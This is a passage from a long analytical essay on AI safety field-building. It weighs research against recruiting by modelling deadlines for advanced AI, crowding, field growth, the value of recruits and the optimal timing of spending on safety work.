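Eight people estimated the probability ratio and five estimated each of the others, all at one institute. The eight had discussed the question first, so their answers weren't independent. A sample like this can show what a few well-informed people thought in 2015, but not that their typical answer was close to the truth.

The answers also varied widely. In the direct-value model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12, which favours late AI by about eight to one, and combining the highest gives 153, which favours early AI. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17.

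These extremes are unlikely, since they require every estimate to lean the same way. The five estimates of relevance and five of crowding form 25 pairs, and 19 of them favour early AI when the probability ratio is held at its median of 0.22. In the growth model, two of the five estimates of past work favour early AI and three favour late AI. The direct-value result is therefore fairly robust to disagreement about relevance and crowding, while the growth result could easily reverse.

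Cotton-Barratt wrote that the two models were designed to err in opposite directions and that the truth probably lies between them. The midpoint of 3.3 and 0.66 on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5, which fits his statement that the models "weakly suggest" paying more attention to early AI. He did not take their output at face value and thought the estimates deserved more work, since replacing one person's figures with another's could reverse the conclusion.

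Cotton-Barratt also asked, without using a model, whether people would naturally do too much or too little about early AI. People tend to prefer problems that are close and concrete, which might lead to too much work on early AI. But they also hate to look silly. Someone who correctly gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will, 99 times out of 100, seem to have wasted those years. Cotton-Barratt guessed that this fear was the stronger influence, so early AI would get too little work. He also saw some risk in doing too much, because if a large group of researchers gave the impression that AI was certain to come soon, and it didn't, they might find it harder to get attention for late AI.

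### If returns are not logarithmic

An appendix to the paper warns that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work". The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption by keeping all the median estimates and changing only how quickly the value of extra work falls as the total grows. Figures above 1 favour early AI.

| Effect of doubling the total work on the value of the next unit | Direct-value model | Growth model |
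|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Divides it by 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Divides it by 2 (logarithmic returns) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Divides it by 2.8 | 10 | 2.1 |

The models differ by a factor of five in every row, but the ranking of early and late AI depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, the direct-value model no longer favours early AI, and the growth model strongly favours late AI. If they diminish faster than logarithmically, both models favour early AI.

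The second row is a realistic possibility, because Cotton-Barratt found a factor of 1.4 in his small simulation of a field with 100 problems, described earlier. When he increased the number of problems to 200, so that the hardest were much harder, doubling the work divided the value of the next unit by 1.9. With that figure, the direct-value model gives 2.8, close to the original result. The advantage for early AI therefore depends partly on whether safety research still has many harder problems to solve, which it probably does, though nobody has counted them.

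The argument would be weakened more if AI safety required a large minimum amount of work. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2014 that some tasks combine a part of unknown difficulty with a part that needs a large and predictable amount of routine work. Suppose making AI safe requires at least 10,000 researcher-years of such work. The field of 600 will have done only about 8,100 in total by a five-year deadline, so an extra year of research would not make AI safe in time and would help only if the deadline were later. Anyone who gives up recruiting to prepare for early AI needs to believe that a fairly small amount of work has a real chance of being enough.

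### How later forecasts change the result

The Future of Humanity Institute researchers' median probability ratio of 0.22 corresponds to about an 18% chance of early AI and an 82% chance of late AI, leaving aside the chance that AI arrives after seventy years or never. Many forecasts are now much shorter. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, but he now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within twenty years.

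If early and late AI are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the direct-value model gives a ratio of 15 and the growth model gives 3. Both then favour early AI, so the choice of growth assumption no longer changes which case takes priority. The growth model favours early AI whenever it is more than a third as likely as late AI.

But the other medians have probably changed too. In 2015 the typical researcher thought people had done three times as much work on late AI as on early AI. If most research since then has concerned systems like today's, that ratio may now be below 1, which would shift the growth model's result back towards late AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2015 survey.

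Ord accepts that work aimed at early AI has special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected, and it applies to the period when society is least prepared. But he objects to the advice that people should only take on projects that produce results within a year or two. In his interview with Wiblin, he estimates that the risk of finishing too late might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. He thinks this loss is small if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much.

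This addresses the worry about finishing too late, but it doesn't allow for crowding. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be five or fifteen years away, and a slow project will produce ten researcher-years of work, all of it after the fifth year. The 50% chance of being too late reduces ten to five, which still looks far better than one year of research now. But that year of research would count towards both deadlines, and in the field of 600 with exogenous growth, it is worth about seven times as much at the early deadline as at the late one. Measured in researcher-years at the late deadline, its expected value is half of seven plus half of one, or four. This reduces the slow project's advantage from 10:1 to 5:4. A project that produced fewer than eight researcher-years would be worth less than the year of research now, but one that produced a hundred would still be worth far more.

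Ord proposes that people specialise. Those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't abandon it just because AI might arrive first. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's idea of separate efforts for early and late AI, though the two started from opposite sides of the argument.

### Whether success is worth as much in both cases

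Cotton-Barratt's models assume that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, drops that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares how good the future would be without an AI takeover if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

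The note's two contributors separately estimated that the future would be 29% and 54% more valuable if the date were 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Reducing the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Both contributors rated 2045 below 2035, largely because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They describe many of the inputs as guesses and say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

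Even if the figures are right, this adjustment is small compared with the differences in crowding that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated. It would reduce an advantage of 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6, though his early and late periods don't match Forethought's dates.

Forethought also counts growth as an advantage of later dates, even though it causes crowding. More time lets money earn returns and researchers train others, and Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. Which effect matters more depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on the early case, where the shortage will probably be of people rather than money. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to start organisations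 or train staff.

How soon the engineer can contribute therefore matters. If she can do useful safety research this year, she is one of the few people who can help if AI comes early. Needing two years of training first would remove much of that advantage and weaken her case for research over recruiting. Forethought adds that research aimed at an early date isn't wasted if AI comes later, because it builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems.

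## The case that good research is the best recruitment, and that a field can grow too large

A reader who replied to Ord in July 2014 doubted that anyone could build a field first and add the research later, because people need something to gather around. The reader argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do more of it, and that talking about research instead attracts people who like talking. If so, the engineer's two options partly overlap, because her year of research might also bring people into the field, and they might be better suited to it than the students on her course.

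In his 2015 paper on movement growth, Cotton-Barratt based his version of this argument on a model of how people join a movement.

### Awareness and inclination

The model describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would regard it if they knew more. People with high awareness and high inclination make up the movement, while people who know a lot about it and dislike it are its opponents. As a movement grows, most people learn more about it and their opinion of it shifts a little.

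Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people but mainly improves their inclination toward the movement. In this model, direct work improves the opinion people form once they hear of the movement, but doesn't raise awareness. It shows that members take the problem seriously and that there is something useful to do. A student who first hears that AI might be dangerous will probably ask what anyone can do about it, and a few good results are a better answer than an invitation to a discussion group.

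Cotton-Barratt thought direct work was usually not an effective way to recruit, except when a movement does too little of it. Critics can then easily complain, and members struggle to explain the movement's purpose. He thought global poverty already had enough proven work, but that a lack of credible research was holding back interest in existential risks. For those risks, he thought choosing research that shows a believable way to help was probably more important than choosing research with the largest immediate effect.

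In 2022 Max Dalton, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that this line of thinking had influenced a lot of community building, mostly for the better. An early reader of Cotton-Barratt was more doubtful, and thought inclination might well be very hard to change. If so, neither advocacy nor good research would bring in many people who weren't already inclined to join.

### What a recruit is worth when the final size is fixed

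As the earlier example of a field that stops at 2,000 showed, extra recruits only bring growth forward if the final size is fixed. Cotton-Barratt values this as

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Moving the whole growth curve forward by a day is like replacing a day's work by the movement at its current size with a day's work at its full size. The gain is the difference between the two.

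In his example, a movement of 10,000 people is growing by 10 a day towards 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring the movement's growth forward by one day, which is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 250 years of work by one person. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years of direct work. That figure falls to about 2.5 years if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, and rises to about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

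The growth rate enters through the time gained. Ten recruits save a whole day when ten people join daily, but only half a day when twenty do. Written with the continuous growth rate g, the value of one recruit in years of work is

(eventual size ÷ current size − 1)/g

The table applies this to the safety field of 600 researchers.

| Size at which the field stops | 10% growth per year | 21% growth | 40% growth |
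|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 years | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| 2,000 | 24 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 164 years | 82 years | 47 years |

Two people who agree on 21% growth can therefore differ by a factor of more than twenty about the value of a recruit, if one expects the field to stop growing at 1,000 members and the other at 10,000. Changing the assumed growth rate from 10% to 40% changes the value by a factor of only 3.5. Faster growth also makes each recruit worth less, which may be surprising when members bring in other members.

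This is because the table counts all the work the field will ever do. If advanced AI arrives before the field stops growing, the calculation should use the field's size at that point instead of its eventual size. If AI arrives in five years and growth continues until then, a recruit is worth about 6 years of work at 10% growth and 13 at 40%. Faster growth therefore strengthens the case for recruiting if AI arrives before growth stops, but weakens it if growth stops well before AI arrives.

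Cotton-Barratt warns that the formula treats work as equally useful no matter when people do it, and that giving early work more weight would favour direct work. The formula also assumes that growth is mostly endogenous. Finally, a recruiter who persuades ten people on the verge of joining uses up some of the people who would have joined next, without replacing them. Cotton-Barratt would discount such recruits by up to a factor of ten.

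### How a quick gain can shrink the field

Some movements can affect their final size. Cotton-Barratt thought most large movements end in a state he calls controversy, in which nearly everyone knows about the movement but only a fraction support it. That fraction depends on what people think of the movement, so a bad impression can do lasting damage.

He imagines a movement of 10,000 people, again growing by 10 a day, that will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once but put off 1% of everyone who might ever have joined. The stunt seems worthwhile if the 1% is calculated from the movement's present size, which gives a loss of 100 people, but the loss at full size is 10,000.

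The 300 recruits bring growth forward by a month, adding about 82,000 person-years of work. If the field is 10,000 people smaller for the first twenty years after growth stops, it loses 200,000 person-years, more than twice as much. The stunt would still produce a net gain if the deadline arrived within about eight years after growth stops. Someone who expects advanced AI soon therefore has less reason to protect the field's eventual size, although opponents can do harm well before the field reaches that size. Cotton-Barratt thought a small group without enemies might influence policy more than a larger group with vocal enemies.

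A small change in opinion can also have a large effect on final size if only unusually sympathetic people join. Suppose that opinions in a population of a billion follow a bell curve, and that people join if they are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. About 72,000 people qualify. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000, an increase of almost half.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the field's strategy and record, and the mistakes they named included alienating outsiders with weird or extreme views. Research seems less likely than publicity to make enemies, which favours it if the field's final size is not yet fixed.

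### Evidence that research attracts researchers

The British government's AI Security Institute has tried to use research to recruit. In May 2025 its alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, published an agenda that breaks proposed safety methods into smaller problems, many of them in established subjects such as theoretical computer science. The team planned to find experts in those subjects who weren't yet working on alignment and pay them to solve the problems. It thought the agenda already had enough questions for ten times as many alignment theorists.

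Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave the reasoning in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argued that well-posed problems motivate scientists, and that many who have heard of alignment may not know which problems matter or how their own tools apply. His remedy is to write the problems down in each discipline's language.

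The response was large for a field of about 600 full-time researchers. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The agenda was meant to attract recruits like the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who received a grant to apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems.

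But the programme offered grants of up to £1 million, and nobody can tell how many applicants came for the problems rather than the money. Some were already in the field, such as LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. A better test would be whether the unsuccessful applicants work on alignment anyway. They may have to wait for another chance at a grant, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

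Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, seems at first to have attracted people through its research, with little funding. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field with data up to June 2026, counts 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025, but finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for the subject. The growth followed some striking early results, including the 2020 series "Circuits", which traced how parts of an image-recognition network work together.

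Two facts weaken the comparison. According to the same history, safety papers of all kinds grew elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, while interpretability papers grew about 9.5-fold, so interpretability attracted work no faster than the field as a whole. The $1 million also excludes what AI companies pay their own interpretability teams.

Papers are a poor measure of recruits. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, and only 22% of the authors in its data had written more than one paper. Some of the others were presumably newcomers who will write more, but many probably contributed once and returned to their usual subject.

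Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, was by contrast central to the early field but faded as large language models gave people real systems to experiment on. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that it published fewer papers than its grants would predict. Its main institutional home, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Most full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety now work on empirical topics, the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* author said in a comment. This fits the idea that people join when they can see results. But much work on agent foundations appears on internet forums, which paper counts miss, and language models would have drawn people towards experiments even if the theory had gone well.

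None of this evidence measures how many people a typical piece of research brings in, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concludes that the best ways to grow a new field remain unclear. Still, the cases suggest that research recruits best when an area is new, when outsiders can see that the work succeeds, and when it leaves problems that outsiders have the skills and money to work on. Another paper in an area that already has hundreds probably changes few minds. Cotton-Barratt's argument was therefore stronger in 2015, when credible safety research was scarce, than it is now that the field publishes thousands of papers a year. It may still hold for work that opens the field to a new discipline.

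For the engineer, a small difference in recruits could decide between running a course and doing research. If each recruit is worth 12 years of work, as in the middle of the table above, a course that brings in one person is worth 12 years, while a year of research that brings in nobody is worth one. If the research also brings in one person, it is worth 13. The findings themselves add only one year in either case, which is why Cotton-Barratt could recommend choosing research partly for how it looks to outsiders.

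### The kind of people that research attracts

That advice has a drawback, because the most attractive research may not be the most useful. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urged researchers to spend less time on understanding networks for its own sake and more on problems that bear directly on safety. The team expected curiosity-driven science to attract more researchers than its value justified, because many find it the most appealing. It wanted some of this work to continue, and was unsure whether the most ambitious version, fully reverse-engineering a network, was overcrowded.

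One commenter had nearly the opposite worry, that much of the field had stopped even trying to solve alignment. A new generation might then give up on fundamental progress without knowing what it had given up. This commenter thought important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, while another replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements. They disagree about which research is best, but on either view the field's existing research matters, because newcomers are likely to do more of the same kind.

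Recruiting through research brings in researchers, but a field may need other people too. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, guneyulasturker (2025) asked what the newer field of AI welfare could learn from AI safety. The post described AI safety field-building as having gone fairly well overall, but reported a common view that its training programmes had become too focused on producing researchers. It gave no figures for this.

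The one substantive answer came from Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for building AI as a set of limited services. He thought AI safety researchers had assumed, almost as dogma, that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. He thought they had therefore neglected other ways to organise intelligence that might be safer. If he is right, recruiting more people through the existing research would spread the mistake. This is one critic's opinion, and many safety researchers would say they have arguments for expecting such systems.

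### The costs of a larger field

Cotton-Barratt added a correction to his paper in November 2017. He had left out the effort that members of a large movement spend on communicating and coordinating, so doubling a movement's size might produce much less than double the value. He had also ignored differences in what people can contribute. He now thought that for some problems the ideal community might be quite small, with as many as possible of the people best placed to help and few others.

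A field of 600 people contains about 180,000 pairs who might need to know about each other's work, and a field of 2,000 contains about two million. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling in size adds only 50% to the field's output. Growing from 600 to 2,000 would then double the output instead of more than tripling it. A recruit who was worth 12 years of work at 21% growth would be worth about 5, measured by what today's average researcher produces, and even less if she is less able than the people already there.

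The need for coordination depends partly on how the field divides its work. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that the most useful alignment research depends on what others are doing, and that people who can't see the whole picture drift towards problems that are elegant or easy to test. But most of the theoretical questions it lists don't depend on progress elsewhere. A field working on such questions could absorb many more people before they got in each other's way.

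Growth can also attract people with different motives. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, an essay by the head of LessWrong, which hosts much of the field's discussion, describes an imaginary scientist whose discoveries attract a crowd. Some newcomers find they can publish flashy results on easier, related problems, and others follow them. Twenty years later the original problems remain unsolved. Good research draws the crowd in this story, so recruiting through research does not prevent this outcome, and Ord's fear that rapid growth would dilute a movement also applies to growth through good research.

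The story is invented, but studies of real sciences have found something similar. An immunologist's review, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, describes Chu and Evans's analysis of 90 million papers, which found that established ideas become harder to challenge as a field grows. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) found that in larger fields of physics, the most-cited 1% of papers generally take a larger share of all citations, leaving less attention for work that breaks with the past. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020, while the total number of papers grew rapidly.

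These findings give some reason to doubt that twice as many researchers will make twice as many breakthroughs. They don't show that a field of 600 is already too large, since AI safety is tiny compared with physics and citation patterns are only a rough guide to progress. In his talk, Irving estimated that alignment research so far totals a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. He called for more people and for fundamentally different approaches. On that view, a physicist or an economist with an unfamiliar method is worth more than another recruit to a popular topic.

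The LessWrong essayist is more worried about who influences the field. In the comments he estimates that more than half of its people, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies. He thinks those companies' incentives shape the whole field's beliefs about how hard alignment is. A patchwork of older disciplines, each studying AI in its own way, might do worse research but be harder to capture.

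One commenter objected that scattered groups are usually easier to capture, since conquerors have often succeeded by playing rivals against each other. The author partly agreed, saying he would feel better about the field if it had more formal membership and something like courts. He also said it should either have grown less or planned better for defending what it had built.

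## Whether growth depends on present effort

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of AI safety's growth to public interest in AI and much of it to active recruiting and training. The cause of this growth matters more than its rate to someone choosing between recruiting and research.

### How many recruits make up for a year of research

Cotton-Barratt's two models compare early AI with late AI, and Sempere's has no deadline, so none of them gives the number of people the engineer would need to recruit. The example below is a new calculation with invented deadlines. Advanced AI arrives in either 3 years or 15, with equal probability. The engineer can spend the coming year on research or on recruiting. Anyone she recruits is as able as she is, would not have joined otherwise, starts work after one year and stays until the deadline.

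With logarithmic returns, extra work is worth its share of the total. The value of an action is therefore the sum, over the possible deadlines T, of

p(T) × extra work by T ÷ total work by T

where p(T) is the probability of that deadline. Forethought similarly weighs each arrival date by its probability and by how much people could achieve if it were the true one.

Suppose first that the field has N researchers and doesn't grow. It will do 3N researcher-years of work by the early deadline and 15N by the late one. The engineer's own year of research adds one researcher-year to either total, so its value is

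½ × 1/(3N) + ½ × 1/(15N) = 0.2/N

A recruit who starts after a year adds two researcher-years by the early deadline and fourteen by the late one. Her value is

½ × 2/(3N) + ½ × 14/(15N) = 0.8/N

One recruit is worth four years of research, so the break-even recruitment rate is 0.25 recruits per person per year, regardless of the size of the field. Four people who each recruited for a year would need to find one new researcher between them.

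If the field grows by 21% a year, it will do about 4.05N researcher-years by year 3 and 86.3N by year 15. If that growth doesn't depend on present effort, the recruit still adds two researcher-years by year 3 or fourteen by year 15, but to larger totals. The engineer's research is then worth 0.129/N and a recruit 0.328/N, so the break-even rate is 0.39.

If growth depends on present effort, the recruit and the people who join because of her form a group that grows at the same rate as the field. The group adds 2.4 researcher-years by year 3 and 70 by year 15. A recruit is then worth 0.709/N, and the break-even rate is 0.18.

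The table gives the results for each kind of growth. It also shows the break-even rate for someone who knows which deadline is right.

| Growth per year | 3-year deadline known | 15-year deadline known | Either equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.25 |
| 21%, exogenous | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.39 |
| 40%, exogenous | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.47 |
| 21%, endogenous | 0.41 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
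| 40%, endogenous | 0.35 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

When the deadline is uncertain, raising the assumed growth rate from 21% to 40% a year changes the break-even rate by at most about a fifth. Switching from endogenous growth, which depends on present effort, to exogenous growth, which does not, doubles the break-even rate at 21% growth and triples it at 40%. The break-even rate is therefore more sensitive to whether growth depends on present effort than to whether the field grows by 21% or 40% a year.

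If both causes contribute to the growth, the break-even rate falls in between. If recruits account for half of the 21%, meaning their group grows at half the field's continuous rate, the break-even rate is 0.29. If they account for about 70%, the effects of crowding and compounding cancel, and the break-even rate is 0.25, the same as in a field that isn't growing.

### Why exogenous growth matters only when the deadline is uncertain

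The second and third rows of the table match the first when the deadline, T years away, is known. By the deadline, the engineer's research adds one researcher-year and a recruit adds T − 1. Both add to the same total, so a larger total reduces their value by the same proportion. The break-even rate is therefore 1/(T − 1) however fast outsiders arrive, which is one half for a three-year deadline and one fourteenth for a fifteen-year deadline.

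When the deadline is uncertain, exogenous growth gives the early deadline more weight. The break-even rate is 1 divided by a weighted average of the years a recruit would work before each deadline. Each deadline's weight is proportional to its probability divided by the total work done by then. Without growth, the early deadline has 83% of the weight and the average is four years. At 21% growth, it has 96% and the average is 2.5 years. At 40%, it has 99% and the average is barely above two years, which is how long a recruit works before the early deadline. The average can't fall below those two years, so exogenous growth can't push the break-even rate above 0.5, the rate for someone certain of the early deadline.

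This makes the probabilities of the deadlines important. If the early deadline has only a 20% chance, the break-even rate at 21% growth falls to 0.26 with exogenous growth and 0.08 with endogenous growth. Counting the field's past work also lowers both rates, because it brings the early total closer in proportion to the later one. If the field had always grown by 21% a year and the deadlines were equally likely, the rates would be 0.32 and 0.11.

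### Why compounding helps less than it seems to

Compounding adds more research when the deadline is further away. If the deadline is in three years, a recruit works for two years and the people she brings in work for less than that, so together they do 2.4 researcher-years, compared with the two she would do alone. If the deadline is in fifteen years, they do 70 researcher-years, compared with 14 alone.

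Even 70 researcher-years are less impressive than they look, because the rest of the field is growing too. A similar dispute about AI progress arose in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture which argued that small advances in AI now could bring dangerous systems much sooner. A defender of the post gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which would be worth far more in ten years if it compounded at 20% a year. A critic replied that when progress is exponential, a push forward saves only the time that everyone else would have taken to make the same progress, and later compounding doesn't increase the time saved.

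The same is true of researchers. If a field of 600 grows by 21% a year, adding one person makes it reach each later size about three days sooner. As in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, she and the people who join because of her stay the same fraction of the field as it grows.

In the example, faster endogenous growth lowers a recruit's value, from 0.71/N at 21% growth to 0.63/N at 40%, because joining a year late reduces it more when the rest of the field is growing quickly. The break-even rate still falls, since the value of the engineer's research drops by a larger proportion.

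### Whether researchers or recruiters cause the growth

The endogenous figures are based on the assumption that each recruit can bring in others but the engineer's year of research attracts nobody. That makes sense if newcomers join because of courses, fellowships and other work by full-time recruiters, and if some of the engineer's recruits go on to do such work.

But if people join because researchers supervise them, hire them or publish work that interests them, each researcher in a field growing by 21% a year brings in about 0.21 new people annually. The engineer would do the same by spending the year on research. A year of recruiting therefore has to bring in 0.18 people to equal the research and another 0.21 to equal the people that research would have attracted. The break-even rate is 0.39, the same as with exogenous growth. At 40% growth it is 0.55, higher than with exogenous growth.

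So a person who thinks the field's own effort causes its growth should set nearly the same standard for recruiting as a person who thinks the growth would have happened anyway.

All of these rates look low, since even 0.55 is little more than one recruit per two years of effort. But the example favors recruiting by assuming that nobody leaves and that a recruit needs only a year to get started. If the typical recruit is half as productive as the engineer, every figure for the uncertain deadline doubles, apart from the allowance for people her research would attract.

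### Cook and Corlouer's model of spending

Funders face a similar choice, because they can spend their money now or let it grow. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled this in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published in October 2022. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants the best possible chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some money on research, written x_R, and some on influence over AI developers, written x_I, and saves the rest. The stock of money, M, changes each year by

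r(t)·M − x_R − x_I

where r(t) is the rate at which unspent money grows. The stock of research, R, changes by

x_R^η·R^α + λ·R

The exponent η determines how quickly returns to a year's spending diminish. Cook guessed 0.3, which means that doubling the spending produces 23% more new research. The exponent α describes how existing research affects the cost of new research. It is positive if past work splits the problem into parts that many people can tackle at once, and negative if progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook set it to zero because he was unsure which effect was stronger. The last term allows research to go out of date. Cook set λ to −0.03, so about 3% of the stock is lost each year.

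Influence follows a similar equation, but it decays much faster, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparation helps little at first, a great deal in the middle and little again near the top. A program then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates.

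In most cases the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital a year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. In a simulation added in November 2022, which varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best rate was 4% to 6% for a funder who had to keep to a single rate. The model has about 40 inputs that users can change, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

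### What slower growth does to the best spending rate

The growth rate in this model applies to money, not researchers. Cook's best guess was that unspent money would grow by 20% a year at first, and that this rate would fall to 8.5% over the next ten years. He also tried a pessimistic setting, with growth falling from 10% to 5% over five years, and a very pessimistic one, with growth of 5% throughout. Slower growth lowered the best spending rate, but the best rate was still higher than both the rate at which funders were spending at the time and the rate at which the money grew.

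The post doesn't explain why slower growth has this effect, but it explains a similar result for the funder's starting capital. A rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep part of the S-curve, while a poor one saves to reach it later. Slower growth means less money is coming, so it probably affects the plan the same way a smaller starting sum does.

There is also an argument for the opposite result, because slow growth makes saving less rewarding. Take a simpler version of the model in which influence doesn't matter and the chance of success rises in proportion to research, with no S-curve. Suppose AGI has an 8% chance of arriving in any given year, and the funder discounts the future by a further 2% a year for other risks. With η at 0.3, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of capital every year, equal to

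(0.10 − 0.3r)/0.7

The best spending rate is 12% a year if money grows by 5%, 10% if it grows by 10%, and 6% if it grows by 20%. In this case, slower growth raises the best spending rate. The effect of growth on a funder's timing therefore depends on the shape of the success curve, about which there is almost no evidence.

Cook's best guess for growth also quickly became outdated. He based it on the effective altruism community's money growing from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022, which he calculated as 21% a year, though it is closer to 18%. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of the later sum, and his company collapsed the month after the post appeared. Without that fortune, growth over the seven years was about 6% a year, close to the very pessimistic setting.

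The equation for money also treats all growth as endogenous, since new money arrives in proportion to the money already there. If $100 grows by 20% a year, spending it today means having $249 less in five years. But if much of that growth comes from new donors who would have appeared anyway, the funder gives up only the $100 and its investment return, which total $150 after five years at 8.5% a year. Large donations from people who got rich through Anthropic would be this kind of growth, because they don't depend on how much today's funders have saved.

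Cook and Corlouer recognised the problem and ran some preliminary experiments with a separate inflow from new funders. They doubted that this would change their advice much. It seems unlikely to reverse it, since they already advised spending more, and assuming that new donors will arrive regardless of present effort makes saving less attractive.

### The alternate model

An appendix describes a second model, which is closer to the engineer's choice. In this model, the funder has a growing stock of resources, including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. Each year the funder can use up part of this stock on direct work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. Cook guessed that the stock would grow by 40% a year at first, with the rate falling towards 20%. At the rate of decay he chose, 61% of the direct work is still useful after one year and 37% after two.

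Under these assumptions, the funder should use the stock slowly at first. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses no more than about 3% of the stock a year in the early period. If the median is 2030, it uses between 5% and 10%.

This seems to support Ord's advice to build first, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. When capacity grows by 40% a year and direct work loses 39% of its value each year, almost any plan will favour waiting. The post's examples of direct work are applying safety ideas to current AI systems and asking developers or policymakers for favours. Research that stays useful for a decade would belong at least partly in the stock that grows, so a low rate of direct work in this model isn't a reason for the engineer to give up research.

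In this model, the greatest effort always began after the most likely arrival date, which puzzled one reader. The explanation is that Cook described the arrival date with a log-normal distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then has a long tail, so its most likely year comes well before its median. With a median of 2040 and a 75% chance of arrival by 2060, the most likely year is about 2027. A plan that saves its greatest effort until after 2027 may still be ready long before 2040.

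The same distribution gives very little probability to an arrival in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer say that taking this possibility more seriously would inevitably raise the initial spending rate.

### If other people do most of the research

Neither model includes research that the funder doesn't pay for, such as work universities do on their own initiative. Cook and Corlouer expect this to be the main model's biggest weakness, especially for people who think AGI is far off. They suggest the omission may not matter much in practice, because the funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and the funder's own schedule "does not matter" if there is a lot.

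We can use the earlier example to test the claim about plentiful outside research. Suppose a field of 600 researchers isn't growing, the two deadlines are the same, and outsiders do ten times as much work as the field by either date. The engineer's research and a recruit are then each worth one eleventh of what they were. Her choice matters less, as Cook and Corlouer say, but the break-even rate is still 0.25.

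The result is different if the outsiders arrive late. Suppose they contribute nothing by year 3 and 90,000 researcher-years by year 15. The engineer's research loses only 15% of its value, because most of that value came from the early deadline. A recruit's value falls by 53%, and the break-even rate rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The engineer's timing therefore matters a great deal, and the case for doing research now is stronger, even though the total amount of outside research by year 15 is the same as before.

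The main model also gives a reason to doubt the claim. Cook and Corlouer suggest roughly accounting for outsiders by raising the discount rate to reflect the chance that someone else solves the problem first. They found that a higher discount rate makes it best to spend more now, so outside research does change the schedule.

Outside research can even make the funder's work more valuable. In the medium-difficulty case, AGI would have a 10% chance of going well if it arrived immediately. On the S-shaped curve, outside work that raised this chance to 50% would make one more unit of preparation 2.8 times as useful. The funder's contribution stops mattering only when outsiders bring the chance of success close to 100%.

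They add that a funder might try to make plentiful outside research more likely. That would be a form of field-building, possibly a very good one, but a model without outside researchers can't show its value.

### Effort that rises as the danger gets closer

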